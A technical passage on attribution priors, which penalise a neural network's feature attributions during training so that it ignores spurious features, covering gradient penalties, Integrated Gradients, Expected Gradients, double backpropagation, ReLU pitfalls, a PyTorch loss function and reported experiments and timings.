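One can also use attributions during training to stop a model from relying on features it should ignore. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, demonstrate the problem with handwritten digits. They added a small grey square to a corner of each image. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Their network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images, compared with 96% when the images had no squares.

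A remedy is to penalise the network whenever its output depends on the square. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, call such a penalty an attribution prior. Training then minimises the average over all examples $(x, y)$ of

$$\ell\big(F_\theta(x),\, y\big) + \lambda\,\Omega\big(A(F_\theta, x)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $\ell$ is the usual loss, $A$ is the list of attributions, $\Omega$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ is its weight. For the grey squares, $\Omega$ can be the sum of the squared attributions of their pixels. Other penalties don't require knowing the unwanted features in advance. For example, Erion and colleagues penalise differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels or related genes.

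### Differentiating through a gradient

Training a model on its own attributions for 100 passes through ImageNet's 1.2 million images takes 120 million attributions, while explaining 10,000 predictions takes only 10,000. Any saving per attribution therefore matters far more during training.

Training must also differentiate every attribution with respect to the parameters. For Input×Gradient, the derivative of the penalty is

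$$\frac{\partial \Omega}{\partial \theta} = \sum_i \frac{\partial \Omega}{\partial A_i}\; x_i\, \frac{\partial^2 F_\theta(x)}{\partial x_i\, \partial \theta}.$$

Software computes these mixed second derivatives by double backpropagation, which runs a second backward pass through the first. It has to keep the intermediate values of both passes in memory, normally for every point on the path when the attribution is a path integral.

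The following PyTorch code computes the loss for one batch using the one-pass formula. `mask` is 1 for the features the model should ignore and 0 for the others.

```python
import torch
from torch.nn.functional import cross_entropy

def loss_with_prior(model, x, y, mask, lam):
    x = x.detach().requires_grad_()
    logits = model(x)
    chosen = logits.gather(1, y[:, None]).sum()
    grad, = torch.autograd.grad(chosen, x, create_graph=True)
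    penalty = (mask * x * grad).pow(2).flatten(1).sum(1).mean()
    return cross_entropy(logits, y) + lam * penalty
```

The option `create_graph=True` records the gradient calculation so that the software can differentiate it. With `retain_graph=True` instead, the code would run without an error, but the penalty would not affect the parameters. The attributions equal IG if the network is an X-DNN without batch normalisation.

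### Penalising the gradient

Ross and colleagues penalize the squared gradient of the log-probabilities, which takes one gradient evaluation per example. On the digits, this restored test accuracy to that of the network trained without the squares. They reduce the gradients of irrelevant features but don't try to raise those of relevant ones, because even a relevant feature should have a small gradient when the input is far from the boundary between two classes.

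The weight $\lambda$ is hard to choose. Validation images from the same source contain the same misleading squares, so the network with the best validation accuracy may be the one that relies on them most. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda$ until the penalty is about as large as the classification loss. They found that being off by a factor of ten made little difference.

A gradient penalty misses features whose effect has saturated. For the earlier function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, the gradient and the penalty are both zero, although the feature accounts for the whole output. A network can therefore satisfy the penalty by becoming flat around the training examples while still depending on the feature. When Erion and colleagues predicted how leukaemia patients' cells respond to drugs, a penalty that favoured similar attributions for related genes improved the predictions,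 but the same penalty on gradients did not improve them significantly.

### Putting IG into the loss

Liu and Avci (2019) used IG instead in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*. Their classifier of toxic comments gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915 and "I am straight" a probability of 0.085. After they added the squared IG attributions of words for identity groups to the loss, the probabilities were 0.141 and 0.144. Accuracy on real comments rose from 95.5% to 95.8%, whereas replacing all identity words with a single placeholder lowered it to 93.9%.

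Training this small network took 1 minute without the penalty, 6 minutes with 10 points per path and 30 minutes with 50 points. These times were for a simplified version in which Liu and Avci treated the word embeddings along the path as constants, so the penalty did not directly change the embeddings. They did this partly because the second derivatives for the embeddings were slow to compute.

### Expected Gradients: one random point per step

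Erion and colleagues' alternative, Expected Gradients, replaces the single baseline with the training data and the sum over points with random sampling:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\!\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

Here $x'$ is a random training example and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The exact attributions add up to the model's output at the input minus its average output over the baselines. In each training step, one draws $k$ pairs of $x'$ and $\alpha$ and averages the results. Other examples from the same batch can serve as baselines, which avoids loading more data.

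Erion and colleagues report that $k = 1$ is enough for training, because the errors average out over many steps, much like the errors from computing the loss on small batches. Explaining a single prediction takes more samples. On synthetic data with 60 features, the attributions settled only after 100 to 200 samples.

A one-sample estimate is guaranteed to be correct only in expectation. Hesse and colleagues credit it with just one of the six axioms, sensitivity (b). This is a little harsh, since linearity and implementation invariance fail only when the calculations being compared draw different samples. Completeness and sensitivity (a) fail even when the samples are the same.

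A penalty can be biased even when the attribution estimate is unbiased, because most penalties use squares or absolute values. In the saturating example with a zero baseline, one sample gives an attribution of 2 half the time and 0 otherwise. The average is correctly 1, but the average of the squares is 2 instead of 1. The excess equals the variance of the samples. More training steps don't remove it, but averaging $k$ samples before squaring divides it by $k$.

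This bias does little harm if the goal is for a feature to have no effect, because the penalty is then zero only when the slope is zero at essentially every point that could be sampled. It matters more for penalties that compare features, because noise can make an unimportant feature look important.

### What ReLUs do to the second derivative

A ReLU's slope is either 0 or 1, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it doesn't exist. Double backpropagation can therefore adjust the weights of active units, but it provides no gradient for switching a unit on or off.

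For a path integral, this makes the derivatives wrong. In the earlier network with two hidden units, the exact IG attribution of $x_1$ at (2, 1) is $6 + \tfrac43 b$ for a bias $b$ between −3 and 0. Raising $b$ raises the attribution at a rate of 4/3 because the first unit switches on earlier along the path. But the gradient at any fixed point on the path changes only when the switch passes that point, so the numerical attribution is a step function of $b$, and software that differentiates it returns 0. Using more points makes the steps smaller, but each step is still flat. Random points have the same problem, so averaging Expected Gradients over training doesn't fix it.

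Smooth activations such as GELU avoid the problem because their second derivative is not zero. The exact formula for one hidden layer also avoids it and gives the correct 4/3.

In an X-DNN with a zero baseline, no unit switches along the path, so differentiating the one-pass formula gives the correct derivative wherever it exists. However, the attributions can jump as the parameters change. For example, the attributions of $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + w x_2)$ at (1, 2) are almost (2, −2) when $w$ is just above −1 and (0, 0) when it is just below. A penalty on the squared attribution of $x_1$ falls from 4 to 0 as $w$ drops below −1, but its derivative with respect to $w$ is zero on both sides, so gradient descent can lower the penalty only by shrinking the weight of 2 on $x_1$.

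Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, argues that such jumps in ReLU networks are not a big problem in practice, because training on batches reduces the instability. This is plausible, since only a few examples in a batch are likely to be near a jump. With piecewise linear activations, Etmann's rules also reduce the computation by about a third for a penalty on the squared gradients of all outputs.

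### The health-survey experiment

Hesse and colleagues tested whether exact attributions make a better penalty by repeating an experiment by Erion and colleagues. The task is to predict from 118 medical attributes whether a person will be alive ten years later. The data come from a survey of 13,000 people, but each network trained on only 100 of them, with another 100 for validation. They ran the experiment on 200 random subsamples.

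With so little data, a model that relies on a few attributes should generalise better. The penalty therefore rewards unequal attributions:

$$\Omega = -\,\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |\bar a_i - \bar a_j|}{n \sum_i \bar a_i},$$

where $\bar a_i$ is the average absolute attribution of feature $i$ and $n$ is the number of features. This is minus twice the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. With two features, average attributions of 2 and 2 give a penalty of 0, 3 and 1 give −0.5, and 4 and 0 give −1. Multiplying all attributions by the same factor changes nothing, so the network can't lower the penalty by scaling its output.

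Hesse and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve to measure how well each network ranked survivors above non-survivors. Among methods that use one gradient evaluation, the one-pass formula on a network without biases did best, ahead of Expected Gradients with one sample and both kinds of gradient penalty. Since removing the biases alone had almost no effect, the improvement probably comes from the better attributions.

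Expected Gradients needed about 32 samples to match the one-pass formula and did slightly better with more. Hesse and colleagues attribute this slight advantage to the formula's fixed baseline and the missing biases. They chose $\lambda$ for Expected Gradients using one sample and kept it for all larger numbers of samples, so a new search might have let the method match the formula with fewer than 32.

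### Time and memory on ResNet-50

Hesse and colleagues also timed both methods while training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using batches of two images on an NVIDIA A100 graphics card. The last row of the table is an extrapolation from their timings.

| | Expected Gradients, 32 samples | One-pass formula |
|---|---|---|
| Time per iteration | 1.12 s | 0.0086 s |
| Memory | 14.57 GB | 4.21 GB |
| One pass through 1.2 million images | 7.8 days | 1.4 hours |

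The one-pass formula is 130 times faster, but 32 samples should take at most about 32 times as long as one. The ratio should be even smaller, because a batch of two leaves much of the graphics card idle and the samples can run in parallel. Hesse and colleagues don't explain the remaining factor of four, which may come from the software, so 32 is a safer estimate of the speedup for 32 samples.

The comparison also uses a figure of 32 samples that comes from a small network trained on survey data, and Hesse and colleagues did not test whether a ResNet-50 needs as many. Erion and colleagues used one sample per training step for their image classifiers. On VGG16, they found that Expected Gradients took nearly the same time and memory as the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues. If one sample is enough for the task, the one-pass formula has little or no speed advantage.

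### Is anyone using the one-pass formula?

Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, fine-tuned image classifiers to focus on objects, using boxes that people had drawn around them. One of their penalties is the negative of the share of positive attribution that falls inside the box. To include IG in the comparison, they used an X-DNN version of ResNet-50, because integrating numerically would have taken too much computation. For images with several kinds of objects, they picked one class at random at each step to avoid a separate backward pass for every class.

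Work from 2025 and 2026 seems to have made little use of the formula. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) trains text classifiers so that their own attributions, defined by the usual path integral, match given word attributions. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) aims to keep attributions stable when an image is rotated or otherwise transformed, and describes the closest earlier methods as relying on local gradients or activations. One likely reason the formula is little used is that most transformers don't meet its conditions.

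Some tasks may not need a penalty on attributions. One of the training objectives in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) uses pictures of clothing with the background replaced by its average. This requires no attributions or second derivatives, but it requires knowing which pixels belong to the object.

A low penalty is also weak evidence that the model ignores a feature. With a black baseline, a penalty on IG has no effect on black pixels and less effect on dark pixels than on bright ones. In Ross and colleagues' digits, the grey square has a brightness of 255 for a 0 but 30 for a 9. For the same gradient, a penalty on squared Input×Gradient would be 72 times smaller for the 9, whereas a penalty on the gradient would be the same for both.

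*Where Not to Learn* (2026) likewise cautions that attributions can agree with human guidance without showing what the model causally relies on. Removing a feature tests that reliance more directly. Ross and colleagues did this with a tumour classifier whose data also included irrelevant measurements of flowers. Removing the flower measurements from the test data lowered accuracy from 92% to 81% for the model trained without the penalty, but barely changed it for the model trained with the penalty.
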